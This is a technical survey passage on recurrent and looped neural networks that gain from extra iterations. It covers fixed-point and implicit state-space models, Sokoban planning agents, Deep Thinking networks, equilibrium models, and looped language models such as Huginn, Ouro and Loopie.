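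That rescaling is nonlinear. A linear network can leave it out of the state, but the stored probabilities then shrink. If each random swap is followed by a print that rules out half the probability, their total falls below a thousandth after ten rounds. Better matrices do not fix this. According to the same study, the gains from state tracking on real-world tasks have been modest so far.

### Fixed-Point RNNs

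Another approach is to keep the cheap diagonal network and run it several times over the same text. Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Point RNNs*, use this to obtain the effect of a full matrix without ever multiplying full matrices along the sequence. If ℓ counts iterations and t counts tokens, their basic update is

hₜ^ℓ = Λₜhₜ₋₁^ℓ + QₜBₜxₜ + (I − Qₜ)hₜ^(ℓ−1)

The matrix Λ is diagonal, so each iteration can use a parallel scan over all the tokens. Q mixes the numbers in the state, but it acts on the result of the previous iteration. At the fixed point, the two versions of hₜ are equal and the equation rearranges to

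hₜ = Qₜ⁻¹Λₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

This is a linear RNN with the full matrix Q⁻¹Λ.

A state of two numbers illustrates the mixing. Suppose the previous state has settled at (1, 0), there is no new input, Λ halves each number, and I − Q passes half of each number to the other. The iterations give (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.25), (0.625, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.3125), approaching the full matrix's result of (0.667, 0.333). A diagonal update alone would leave the second number at zero, but here it receives half of the first at the second iteration.

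Movahedi and colleagues trained a one-layer model on the five-object test with sequences of 16 rearrangements, allowing at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 iterations. Performance dropped when the limit was below the sequence length. The parallel scan would save nothing over an ordinary RNN if every task needed as many iterations as tokens. But drawing the limit at random during training, with an average of four, preserved most of the ability to handle longer sequences. On arithmetic with brackets, accuracy stopped rising after about 20 iterations, although the test sequences had 40 to 256 symbols. Accuracy there reached only 0.28, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, compared with 0.20 for DeltaNet.

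This design can run more iterations at inference. The model iterates until the largest change is less than a tenth of the largest output value, or until it reaches a limit that the user sets. But extra iterations help only until the model reaches the fixed point.

### Implicit state-space models

Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Language Models are RNNs*, also iterate to a fixed point, but feed the previous output into the gates as well. At iteration s, the model computes

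hₜ^s = Λ(zₜ^(s−1), xₜ)hₜ₋₁^s + u(zₜ^(s−1), xₜ)

zₜ^s = f(zₜ^(s−1), hₜ^s, xₜ)

The output z starts at zero. Within one iteration, the gates Λ and the new content u do not depend on h, so the update is linear and the scan works. From one iteration to the next, h changes z and z changes the gates. At the fixed point, the new state is therefore a nonlinear function of the previous one, as in an LSTM. The token x enters at every iteration, so this is a recurrent-depth network with input injection, built from the same kind of layer as Mamba.

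In training, the model iterates on the whole text at once. When it writes text, it can iterate on one token until the output settles, then move on to the next. It can therefore extend its computation on a single prediction, which most modern RNNs cannot do, according to Gladstone and colleagues.

An ordinary Mamba-2 model needed 16 layers to track 32 rearrangements of five objects, and it failed on longer sequences. The implicit version, also trained on 32 rearrangements, handled up to 128 by using more iterations. The extra steps at inference helped, but they went to longer inputs rather than to harder inputs of the same length.

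In a second test, Schöne and colleagues varied difficulty by mixing easy tokens with ones that required tracking, in sequences of 256. Hard tokens made up a tenth of the tokens in training and half in testing. Ordinary Mamba-2 models did no better than chance. Implicit models succeeded after training with as few as eight iterations, while a nonlinear RNN would need 256 sequential steps. When tested with no limit on iterations, the implicit models used a similar number whatever their limit in training, which suggests that they had learned similar procedures.

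Schöne and colleagues also trained implicit language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on 207 billion tokens, and these outperformed their ordinary counterparts on standard benchmarks. The implicit models ran their layers several times per token, so part of the advantage may come from the additional computation. They still show that the restriction comes from how developers normally run Mamba layers, not from the layers themselves. As with Fixed-Point RNNs, the input determines how many iterations are useful, and more iterations stop helping once the state settles.

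### Looping a whole Mamba model

Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, use a simpler kind of iteration, familiar from looped transformers. They run a complete stack of Mamba-2 layers M over the text and feed its output back in at the bottom:

h^r = M(h^(r−1)), for r = 1, …, R

The starting point h⁰ is the encoded text. The model does not inject the input afterwards, and it stops after R loops whether or not the result has settled.

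One of their tests is arithmetic in which every result wraps round at 23. For 5 × 7 − (3 + 4) the ordinary answer is 28, so the model should output 5, without writing any intermediate results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations, each from the best of three training runs:

| Distinct layers | Loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
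|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 55.6 | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| 12 | 2 | 95.7 | 82.0 | 38.4 |
| 24 | 1 | 96.1 | 89.5 | 37.5 |

The last three models do the same amount of computation, but the one with the fewest distinct layers performs best. Reusing layers seems to suit a task that repeats the same few operations. On a 32-hop retrieval task similar to following pointers, a single layer scored 41 percent when run once and 99 percent when run six times.

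On ordinary text, the result was the opposite at matched compute. Six layers had a perplexity of 22.0 when run once and 20.0 when run four times, but 24 distinct layers reached 16.2. Looping improves a model of a given size, but when memory is not a constraint, more distinct layers predict text better.

Yu and colleagues trained their language models with a fixed number of loops, and these models work badly with fewer. One trained with four loops had a perplexity of 14.7 after the fourth, 465 after the third and more than 46,000 after the first. To let easy tokens stop early, the researchers added a small gate that estimates after each loop whether a token is finished. But in a Mamba model, each loop has its own state running along the text, so a token that stops after loop 1 never updates the states of loops 2 to 4. Later tokens are then processed using states that lack those updates, which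 raised perplexity from about 12 to nearly 600 in the larger model.

CHASE removes most of the damage by continuing to train the model with such gaps. The 370-million-parameter version ran an average of 2.04 loops per token and reached a perplexity of 12.3, compared with 12.1 for the original model with all four loops. It ran up to 1.83 times as fast on large batches of text, but the smaller model gained no speed on a single text. The method works only for pure Mamba-2 models so far, because attention layers in a hybrid model store information about each token separately, so skipping loops leaves gaps there too.

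CHASE therefore varies computation from token to token, but only up to the trained maximum of four loops. The formula allows a fifth loop, but Yu and colleagues did not test one, and the poor results at untrained loop counts suggest it may work poorly.

### A memory that runs along the loops

Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *StateLoop*, combine iteration and linear recurrence the other way round. Their model is a looped transformer, so it has no recurrence along the text. Instead, each token has an additional state that a Mamba-style update carries from one loop to the next. If Hᵏ is the output of loop k and Pᵏ a linear projection of it after normalisation, the state changes by

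Sᵏ⁺¹ = gᵏSᵏ + (1 − gᵏ)Pᵏ

where the gate g has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state and depends on Hᵏ. The next loop then receives Hᵏ plus a projection of the new state. Without this memory, a looped model has to keep any intermediate result it will need later in the same numbers that it is currently working on.

In a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four loops, the memory lowered perplexity on the Pile, a large text collection, from 7.79 to 7.61. It added 1.4 percent to the time per token, whereas a fifth loop without the memory would have added 25 percent. In smaller models, the improvement grew from about 0.14 with three loops to 0.30 with seven.

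Part of that improvement comes from the additional layers. With seven loops, perplexity was 9.34 without the state, 9.25 with a state that the model reset at every loop, and 9.04 with one that persisted. The state also has to keep changing. When Song and colleagues froze it after three updates and let the transformer continue, perplexity rose to 18.41.

Each of these models ran with the same number of loops at inference as in training. The growing advantage therefore comes from comparing separately trained models, and it doesn't show whether a model trained with seven loops would gain anything from an eighth.

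## Recurrent networks trained to gain from extra steps

Few of the looped models described so far gain from running more iterations than they ran in training, unless the input is longer or harder to read. The clearest exceptions predate the claim by Gladstone and colleagues and are far smaller than a language model. These networks play a box-pushing game, add up bits or solve mazes, and they get better when they run longer on a problem they have already seen in full.

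### An agent that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there and the level is lost.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network to play levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. Its main component is a convolutional LSTM, an LSTM whose state is laid out like the board. Each square has its own list of numbers, and the network updates that list mainly from the numbers at the same square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Three such layers form a stack, and the stack runs three times per move. If f is one run of the stack and iₜ the encoded picture of the board before move t, then

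sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

The network therefore combines both kinds of recurrence. It iterates three times on a fixed picture, then carries its state over to the next move. Guez and colleagues call it DRC(3,3), short for deep repeated convolutional LSTM with three layers and three repeats.

The network learned to play by reinforcement learning. It earned points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing levels, and became more likely to repeat actions that led to more points. It was given neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels. A version with fully connected LSTM layers, which have no grid, solved 74 percent.

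Three runs per move is still a fixed amount of computation. To test whether the trained network could benefit from more, Guez and colleagues replaced its first few actions with ones that do nothing. Each time, the board stays the same, so the network sees the same picture again and updates its state three more times. With up to ten of these extra steps, it solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty, while a fully connected LSTM did not improve.

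Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a replica and studied the effect. They define a thinking step as a step in which the network receives the same observation again and the game ignores the action it chooses. Six thinking steps at the start of a level, which amount to 18 more runs of the stack, raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps, the success rate dropped slightly.

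They also tested DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per observation. Like an ordinary RNN, it makes one update per input. It too solved more levels when given the same observation several times.

### How the plan grows

The extra steps could help for some trivial reason, so several researchers looked inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's state. One probe used the numbers for a single square to predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another predicted how the player would next enter the square. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of what the agent is going to do.

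Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 more runs of the stack, and the map became more accurate over those runs. The map also affects what the agent does. They built levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and edited the state so that the plan avoided the short one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of the levels, depending on which layer they edited. Edits meant to send a box the long way round succeeded in 56 to 81 percent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of the levels.

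Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual numbers in the state. Certain numbers at each square stand for one direction each, and a high value for "right" means that a box on this square will go right. Suppose a box has to move down twice and then right twice to reach its target. The computation goes roughly as follows:

1. The encoded picture raises "down" at the box's square and "right" at the square next to the target.
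2. At each run of the stack, the weights extend both pieces of the path by a few squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights pass these back along the path, which erases its last few squares and lets another route take over.
4. If two routes compete at a square, the direction with the higher value suppresses the other.

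Additional steps help because a path grows by only a few squares per run, so a long path needs more runs before its two ends meet. The agent prefers short paths because they usually connect first. Without enough runs, the agent may act on a half-finished plan. In levels that the 2024 replica solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early.

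More steps do not remove every limit. Taufeeque and colleagues built long zigzag corridors of increasing size, and the replica solved them up to 15 × 15 squares but failed from 16 × 16 on, however many thinking steps it had. In the 2025 study, the researchers made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level. The stronger weights kept longer paths stable, so signal strength may limit performance on large boards as well as the number of steps.

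### Pacing in circles

The trained agent often starts a level by walking in a circle back to where it began, without touching any boxes. It loses 0.1 points for every move, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent circles to get more runs of the stack before it commits to a push. They tested this in several ways.

Most of the circles began within the first five moves, when the plan is least complete. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75 percent of these early circles. In 60 percent of the levels, replacing a circle with the same number of thinking steps left at least the next 30 moves after it unchanged. The plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved faster during circles than at comparable moments outside them.

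They also trained versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same. Some circles may still be accidental, but it is hard to see why accidental circling would depend on the penalty for standing still.

Pacing also helps explain how the network learned to use repeated observations, even though nobody included any in its training. An agent that walks in a circle sees a series of boards that differ only in the player's position, and it updates its state at each one. Finishing a level earns 10 points and each move loses 0.1, so a few extra moves are worthwhile if they prevent a push that makes the level unsolvable. Training on Sokoban therefore rewarded further updates on almost the same input.

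The benefit appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps of play, up to 50 million. Copies whose state contained a more readable plan also gained more from five thinking steps. In the replica, the gain on medium levels later shrank slowly as training continued, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network had become better at pacing when it needed to.

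### Deep Thinking networks

The Sokoban agent trained and played on boards of the same size. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked whether a network could train on small problems and then solve larger ones just by iterating for longer. Their networks, later known as Deep Thinking networks, repeat a block of four convolutional layers and output the whole solution at once. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position, so a network trained on small mazes can run on larger ones.

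They used three tasks. In the first, called prefix sums, the network receives a string of bits and has to mark at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For 1 0 0 1 0 1, the answer is 1 1 1 0 0 1. In the second, it has to draw the shortest path through a maze, and in the third, find the best move in a chess puzzle from the website Lichess. An answer counts as wrong if even one bit or pixel is wrong.

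After training on 32-bit strings with ten iterations, the networks got only 31 percent of 40-bit strings right when they ran for ten iterations again. With more iterations, accuracy rose above 90 percent. A network of the same depth with no repeated layers got 25 percent right and could not run for longer.

The maze networks, trained on 9 × 9 mazes, solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes with the 20 iterations used in training and over 70 percent with five more. The gains on chess puzzles were modest. Schwarzschild and colleagues sorted the puzzles by how hard human players found them, which they note may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs.

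The output layers can read the state at any iteration, so researchers can watch an answer form. In the bit strings, the early positions settled before the later ones. In one maze, the network had marked two routes by the fourth iteration and had the correct path by the seventh. At the ninth, a few pixels flipped and the answer was wrong again.

### Overthinking

Bansal and colleagues call this kind of decline overthinking. When they ran the earlier networks for many more iterations than in training, accuracy on slightly larger problems rose to a peak and then, in some cases, collapsed completely. Schwarzschild and colleagues had partly hidden the problem with a simple stopping rule that took the answer from the iteration with the highest confidence.

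Two features of the original design make overthinking likely. The network receives the problem as input only once, so it cannot recover any detail that the state loses. Training also evaluates the answer only after a fixed number of iterations, so the weights may produce a good answer at iteration 30 and ruin it at iteration 31 without any penalty.

The cure for the lost details is input injection, which Bansal and colleagues call recall. An additional layer merges the problem with the state.

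For the fixed number of iterations, they introduced a training method called progressive loss. With a maximum of 30 iterations, one training step might go like this:

1. Draw a random number of iterations to run first, such as 12, and a random number to run afterwards, such as 7. The two together may not exceed 30.
2. Run the block 12 times and keep the resulting state, but ignore how the network arrived at it.
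3. Treat that state as a new starting point, run the block 7 more times, and compare the output with the correct answer.
4. Adjust the weights according to what those last 7 iterations did.

The next training step might use 3 and 20. Since the weights never receive credit for a particular iteration number, they have to improve the answer from whatever state they are given, including one that contains mistakes. Bansal and colleagues combine this with the usual error after a full run of 30 iterations:

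L = (1 − α) L_full + α L_progressive

The best value of α was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes. A value of 1 ignores the full run.

They then tested the networks on much larger problems, still training on 32 bits and 9 × 9 mazes:

| Training and design | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cure | 0% | fails |
| Progressive loss only | almost none | fails |
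| Recall only | about 97%, but in twice as many iterations | 83% |
| Both | 97% | 97% |

Recall accounts for most of the improvement. The random starting point also helps. Accuracy on the long strings fell from 97 to 90 percent when every run started from the beginning and only its length varied. On chess puzzles, the two methods together raised accuracy by about 4 percent. Networks that lacked either one became seriously less accurate after about 70 iterations, while those with both held their accuracy.

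In the long strings, the last bit of the answer depends on the first bit of the input, 511 positions away. A convolutional layer passes information only to the next position, and one iteration with recall has five layers, so the information needs about a hundred iterations to get there. The networks never ran more than 30 iterations in training, but they reached their best accuracy on these strings after about 200.

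Bansal and colleagues also ran the network for 2,000 iterations on 100 mazes of size 201 × 201. It solved 74, and in 20 of the others it got one pixel wrong out of more than 166,000.

Researchers dispute whether such a network has learned an algorithm. Knutson and colleagues argued in 2024 that these networks generalise poorly and do not implement correct algorithms, a criticism that Taufeeque and colleagues mention in their Sokoban study. The large mazes differ from the training mazes only in size, so solving them does not show that the network could handle other kinds of maze, such as those with loops or open rooms.

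### Forgetting the starting point

Bansal and colleagues also changed the state of networks that had already solved a maze. When they set the whole state to zero after 50 iterations, the networks with recall solved the maze again. When they swapped in the state from a different maze, these networks replaced that maze's solution with the correct one for the input maze. A network without recall would have kept the solution to the wrong maze, because the state was its only source of information about the maze.

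Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) generalized this observation in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They call a network path independent if, for a given input, it settles into the same behavior from any starting state. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent. Starting from 9, it gives 5, 3, 2 and 1.5; starting from 0, it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Both sequences approach 1. The rule x → x + 1 is not path independent, because its result depends on where it starts and how long it runs.

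To measure this in a trained network, the researchers run it on two inputs until its state settles, then run it again on each input, starting from the other input's final state. The score is 1 if each input's new final state points in the same direction as its first one. On 13 × 13 mazes, one network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, while another with a score of 0.32 solved 87 percent. When the researchers searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, they reduced the second network's accuracy to zero but did not affect the first's.

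Across many networks, a high score went along with high accuracy on larger problems, provided the networks ran for long enough. Networks with low scores got worse when they ran for longer than in training. This could be a coincidence, since a well-trained network may simply be good at everything, so Anil and colleagues intervened directly. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in three ways:

- With random noise as the starting state for half of the examples, path independence and accuracy both rose.
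- With a random number of iterations at each training step, both rose as well.
- With a penalty for reaching the same state from different starting points, both fell.

Some networks trained with only five layers of depth did badly at that depth, even on problems of the training size. They reached perfect accuracy only when they ran for many more iterations.

A network can be path-independent even if its state never stops changing. One maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states and still solved more than 99.9 percent of the mazes. Path independence requires input injection, because a network that receives the problem only at the start loses that information once its state no longer depends on the starting state.

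Repeating the last word harms a simple RNN because its state is its only record of the earlier words. A maze network can safely lose its state because the state contains only work in progress and the network receives the whole maze again at every iteration. The Sokoban agent can too, since each picture shows the entire board.

### Keeping the state from growing

Recall and progressive loss make a network more likely to settle but do not guarantee it. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) found that many networks with recall fail because the numbers in their state keep growing. They measured each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and found it was usually above 1. A block that stretches the state by 10 percent at each iteration makes it 17 times as large after 30 iterations, which may cause no trouble in training,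 but almost 200 million times as large after 200.

Their solution is to make the block a contraction, which means that one iteration always brings any two states closer together:

‖g(s, x) − g(s′, x)‖ ≤ K ‖s − s′‖, with K below 1

A classical theorem by Banach guarantees that repeating such a step leads to a single fixed point from any start, so the network is path independent by design. Bear and colleagues build the block from parts that cannot stretch:

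- They divide the weights of each layer that acts on the state by slightly more than its spectral norm.
- They use only simple functions that never increase the distance between two numbers.
- Many networks add a block's output to its input, s + B(s), which can stretch the state even if B alone doesn't. They replace the sum with a weighted average, (1 − γ)s + γB(s).
- They leave the weights for the injected problem unrestricted. The problem adds the same amount to both states, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

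K has to be below 1 but close to it. If K were 0.5, a signal that needs 20 iterations to cross the maze would arrive at less than a millionth of its original strength. If K were 0.99, it would keep more than 80 percent.

Bear and colleagues trained 30 networks of each type on 32-bit strings, with 32 numbers per position instead of the 400 that Bansal and colleagues used. On 512-bit strings, 28 of the 30 constrained networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy, compared with 2 of the 30 with recall alone. So the earlier success with recall depended partly on very wide networks.

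The constraint has drawbacks. Constrained networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so Bear and colleagues had to start with 17 × 17 mazes. Anil and colleagues had left their networks unconstrained because it was unclear whether forcing a contraction would limit what a network can learn.

A network whose state is guaranteed to settle can still settle on a wrong answer. On chess, the constrained networks did about as well as the others and reached the same ceiling. Bear and colleagues also tried the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They trained on 15 cities with 45 iterations and tested on 30 cities with 120. The trips averaged 6.02 in length, much better than 15.0 for a random order but far worse than 3.50 for always going to the nearest unvisited city.

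### What training has to supply

An extra step helps only if the network has learned to make useful progress from the state left by the previous step. The simplest way to train this is to vary the number of iterations. The CHASE models, which always trained with four loops, worked badly with three because training had never required a usable answer after the third. Progressive loss, random depths and random starting states all prevent the weights from relying on a particular count. Varying the count is not strictly necessary. The 2021 networks trained with a fixed count and still gained from a few more iterations, but their performance declined with further ones.

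Rewarding a network for finishing early seems to make it perform worse on long runs. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment by weighting errors more heavily at later iterations. The resulting networks solved only 72 percent of the 512-bit strings. They solved almost 94 percent of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 ones.

The training problems must also require more than one step. In Sokoban, a careless push can make the level unsolvable, and in a maze, information has to travel from one end to the other. If a network could solve the training problems in a single pass, training would not push it towards a step that helps when repeated. This may be why the constrained networks failed to learn a general method from the smallest mazes.

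The network's architecture also matters. The fully connected LSTM played the same Sokoban levels for the same rewards, but thinking steps did not help it. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so a step that extends a path at one square can extend it again further along. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each part of the board, so it would have to learn the same step separately for each part.

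These results contradict any general claim that RNNs cannot use more computation without new information. They do not contradict the weaker claim about "most modern RNNs", because the networks that gain are small, specialised and trained on puzzles they are shown in full. Puzzles also have an unlimited supply of easy examples and a clear measure of size. Ordinary text has neither, so the same conditions are much harder to arrange for a language model.

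## Language models with recurrent depth

Ordinary text encourages a network to learn a repeatable step less than puzzles do, but developers have still trained language models with billions of parameters that run the same layers over each token several times. These models differ most in how many iterations they run and whether a user can change that number after training.

### The Universal Transformer

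An ordinary transformer has a stack of blocks, each with its own weights. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, replaced the stack with a single block and applied it repeatedly. In each iteration, attention first exchanges information between all the tokens, and a small network then revises each token's vector separately. If Hᵗ is a table with one row per token after iteration t, the update is, leaving out some rescaling,

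Aᵗ = Hᵗ⁻¹ + Pᵗ + Attention(Hᵗ⁻¹ + Pᵗ)

Hᵗ = Aᵗ + Transition(Aᵗ)

P consists of fixed numbers that encode each token's position and the iteration number. The block has the same weights in every iteration, but these numbers let it behave differently in the first and the sixth.

The recurrence runs over successive revisions of the same tokens, so the model can revise all of them in parallel, which an LSTM cannot do. The number of iterations can be fixed in advance, or the model can set it separately for each token with the method Graves introduced for RNNs. When one token stops early, the model copies its vector unchanged until the others have finished. Dehghani and colleagues also showed that, under certain assumptions, the model is Turing complete, unlike a transformer with a fixed stack of layers.

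### Deep equilibrium models

If a block runs over the same input many times, each iteration often changes the state less than the one before. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed this in several looped language models and decided to calculate the endpoint directly. Their model looks for a state z that satisfies

z = f(z, x)

where f is the block and x is the input, which enters every time the computer evaluates f. Any general method for solving equations will do.

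Such a method can take far fewer steps than plain iteration. For example, the rule z → cos z, which acts on a single number, has a fixed point at about 0.739. Starting from 0, plain iteration gives 1, 0.540, 0.858 and 0.654, and reaches only 0.731 after ten steps. Newton's method, which uses the slope of the function to choose its next guess, gives 1, 0.750 and 0.739. Finding exact slopes takes too much computation when the state has many thousands of numbers, so Bai and colleagues used a variant that estimates them from its earlier guesses.

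Solving for the endpoint also saves memory in training. To find out how each weight affected the answer, a computer normally works backwards through every step and has to store all the intermediate states. At a fixed point it needs only the last one. Take the rule h = ah + x with a = 0.5 and x = 1, which settles at h = 2. If a changes by a tiny amount da, the settled state changes by dh = h da + a dh, which rearranges to

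dh/da = h / (1 − a) = 4

The calculation uses only the settled state, not the path that led to it. In experiments on Wikipedia text, this reduced memory use by up to 88 percent. The implicit state-space models of Schöne and colleagues apply the same idea to Mamba layers.

An equilibrium model takes more solver steps on some inputs than on others, but running it for longer only gives a more exact solution to the same equation. The solver also adds computation of its own. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that on image classification, networks that simply repeated a shared layer could be faster and more accurate than equilibrium models. Most of the larger language models that followed also iterate without a solver.

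### The parts of Huginn

In 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, applied the methods of the Deep Thinking networks to language. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers: two opening layers P, a core R of four layers, and two closing layers C. For a text x and r iterations, it computes

e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

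sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The output p contains the probabilities for the next token. Only the core repeats, so the opening layers can specialise in reading tokens and the closing layers in predicting them.

The core starts with input injection. Each token has 5,280 numbers in e and 5,280 in its state. The model concatenates the two lists, and a weight matrix maps the resulting 10,560 numbers back to 5,280. Adding the lists worked just as well in small test models, but concatenating them worked best at full size.

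The state starts as random noise, so the core has to learn to reach a good answer from any starting point. Anil and colleagues found that this kind of training makes a network more path independent, and Geiping and colleagues adopted it for that reason. They also rescale the numbers before and after every attention and feed-forward step in a layer. Most arrangements of this rescaling worked in small models, but the large model did not train without the one they chose.

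The number of iterations is also random, drawn separately for each training text from a distribution with an average of about 32. Most draws fall below the average and a few are far above it. The core therefore cannot rely on stopping at a particular iteration, as the CHASE language models did.

Backpropagating through dozens of iterations would take a great deal of memory, so training backpropagates through only the last eight. The earlier iterations are run without being recorded, much like the first step of progressive loss. The opening layers still learn from every text, because their output e enters the core at each recorded iteration.

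### One token's route through the model

One of the test questions that Geiping and colleagues examined begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette". With 32 iterations, the token "3" takes this route:

1. The model looks up the vector for "3". Two opening layers combine it with information from "Claire makes a" to produce e, which takes 2 layer applications.
2. The model fills the token's state with random numbers.
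3. It merges the state with e and sends the result through the four core layers. In each of them, attention can read from the earlier words at the same stage of their own computation. This takes 4 applications.
4. It merges the new state with the same e and runs the core again, 31 more times. That adds 124 applications.
5. Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

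With 32 iterations, the total is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications, using the weights of eight layers. One iteration would take 8 applications, and 64 iterations would take 260.

Geiping and colleagues also traced how the states move. For many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point. The state for this "3" soon entered an orbit, repeatedly passing through similar values. Some other states kept drifting in one direction, which might help the model count its iterations. Unlike training an equilibrium model, training Huginn does not require a fixed point, and an orbit is not necessarily a fault, as the maze network that ended in a cycle showed.

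Huginn has few parameters but takes a lot of computation to run. During training, it did about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters.

### Ouro

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a model, Ouro, without separate opening and closing layers, a random start or input injection. The whole stack of layers runs four times, and each pass after the first receives only the output of the previous one. The version with 1.4 billion parameters has 24 layers, so it makes 96 layer applications per token. The version with 2.6 billion has 48 layers and makes 192.

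The team had planned on eight passes. With eight, the training error repeatedly jumped and the weight adjustments swung back and forth, perhaps because small disturbances grew over so many repetitions. After three trillion tokens, the team cut the number to four. At the same point, they made the larger model by duplicating each of the 24 layers and continuing to train.

Ouro always runs four passes in the rest of its training. It makes a prediction after each pass, and all four predictions count towards the training error, so a user can stop it after one, two or three passes and get a usable prediction, or let a learned exit gate decide when to stop. Ouro can also run for more than four passes, but its results usually get worse.

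### Nanbeige4.2 and Loopie

The models of 2026 run fewer iterations. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report from a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a 22-layer model that runs the whole stack twice. The laboratory trained it on 28 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as Huginn was trained on. In the laboratory's experiments, further passes improved the model only marginally and made training substantially slower and less stable. Even with two passes, the looped model learned only about 75 percent as efficiently from each token as a standard transformer.

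Loopie, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in such a model contains many small networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Loopie has 20 billion parameters in total, of which about 2 billion are active at a time. Its 27 layers also run twice, but in a different order:

| Order | Sequence for three layers and two iterations |
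|---|---|
| Whole stack repeated, as in Ouro | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 |
| Each layer repeated, as in Loopie | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 |

Gao and colleagues argue that repeating the whole stack makes conflicting demands on each layer. If a 48-layer model runs twice, its third layer has to work at both step 3 and step 51, when the vectors have changed a great deal. Repeating each layer immediately keeps its two jobs similar. In a test on a smaller Loopie, repeating the whole stack worked slightly better at first, but repeating each layer immediately overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

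Because of the order in which Loopie applies its layers, the output of its top layer never returns to the bottom within the same token. This is a drawback on problems with many steps, because the model can't finish one step of reasoning and then start the next with the same layers. In that respect it resembles an ordinary 54-layer transformer whose neighbouring layers share weights in pairs.

Loopie's developers chose two iterations because they wanted the best model for a given amount of training. Loopie scored higher on average than a 48-layer model without loops that took about the same time per training step. Loopie does about 1.4 times as much arithmetic, so the two models were not matched on compute. It makes up the time because storing fewer layers frees memory, which lets each processor handle twice as many texts at once. Gao and colleagues say that more iterations may still be useful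 where computation at inference is cheap. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a method for training mixture-of-experts models with more loops, but its largest model has 1.7 billion parameters.

### Converting a finished model

Developers can also add loops to a pretrained model. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with three open models of about a billion parameters in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*. In the 22-layer TinyLlama, they used layers 1 to 4 as the opening, layers 11 to 18 as the repeated core, and layers 19 to 22 as the closing, and removed layers 5 to 10.

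It may seem odd that layer 11 can make sense of the output of layer 18. The layers of a transformer don't replace a token's vector but add to it, so they all read and write roughly the same format. The converted model still needs a good deal of training to use its loop well, and McLeish and colleagues found several things that helped:

- They let the average number of iterations rise gradually during training. Early training then costs less, and the final model is no worse.
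- They first trained on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text to repair the damage from the missing layers, and only then added mathematics and other specialised material.
- They changed the method for adjusting the weights, because the usual one caused sudden jumps in the error.

Like Huginn, the converted models start from noise, receive the input at every iteration and train with a random number of iterations. One version, trained with an average of four iterations, could run for one to 32 and solved about twice as many school mathematics problems with 32 as with one. At 32 iterations, it applies layers 4 + 8 × 32 + 4 = 264 times per token. An earlier conversion by Bae and colleagues, which used two or three iterations, got worse when it ran for more.

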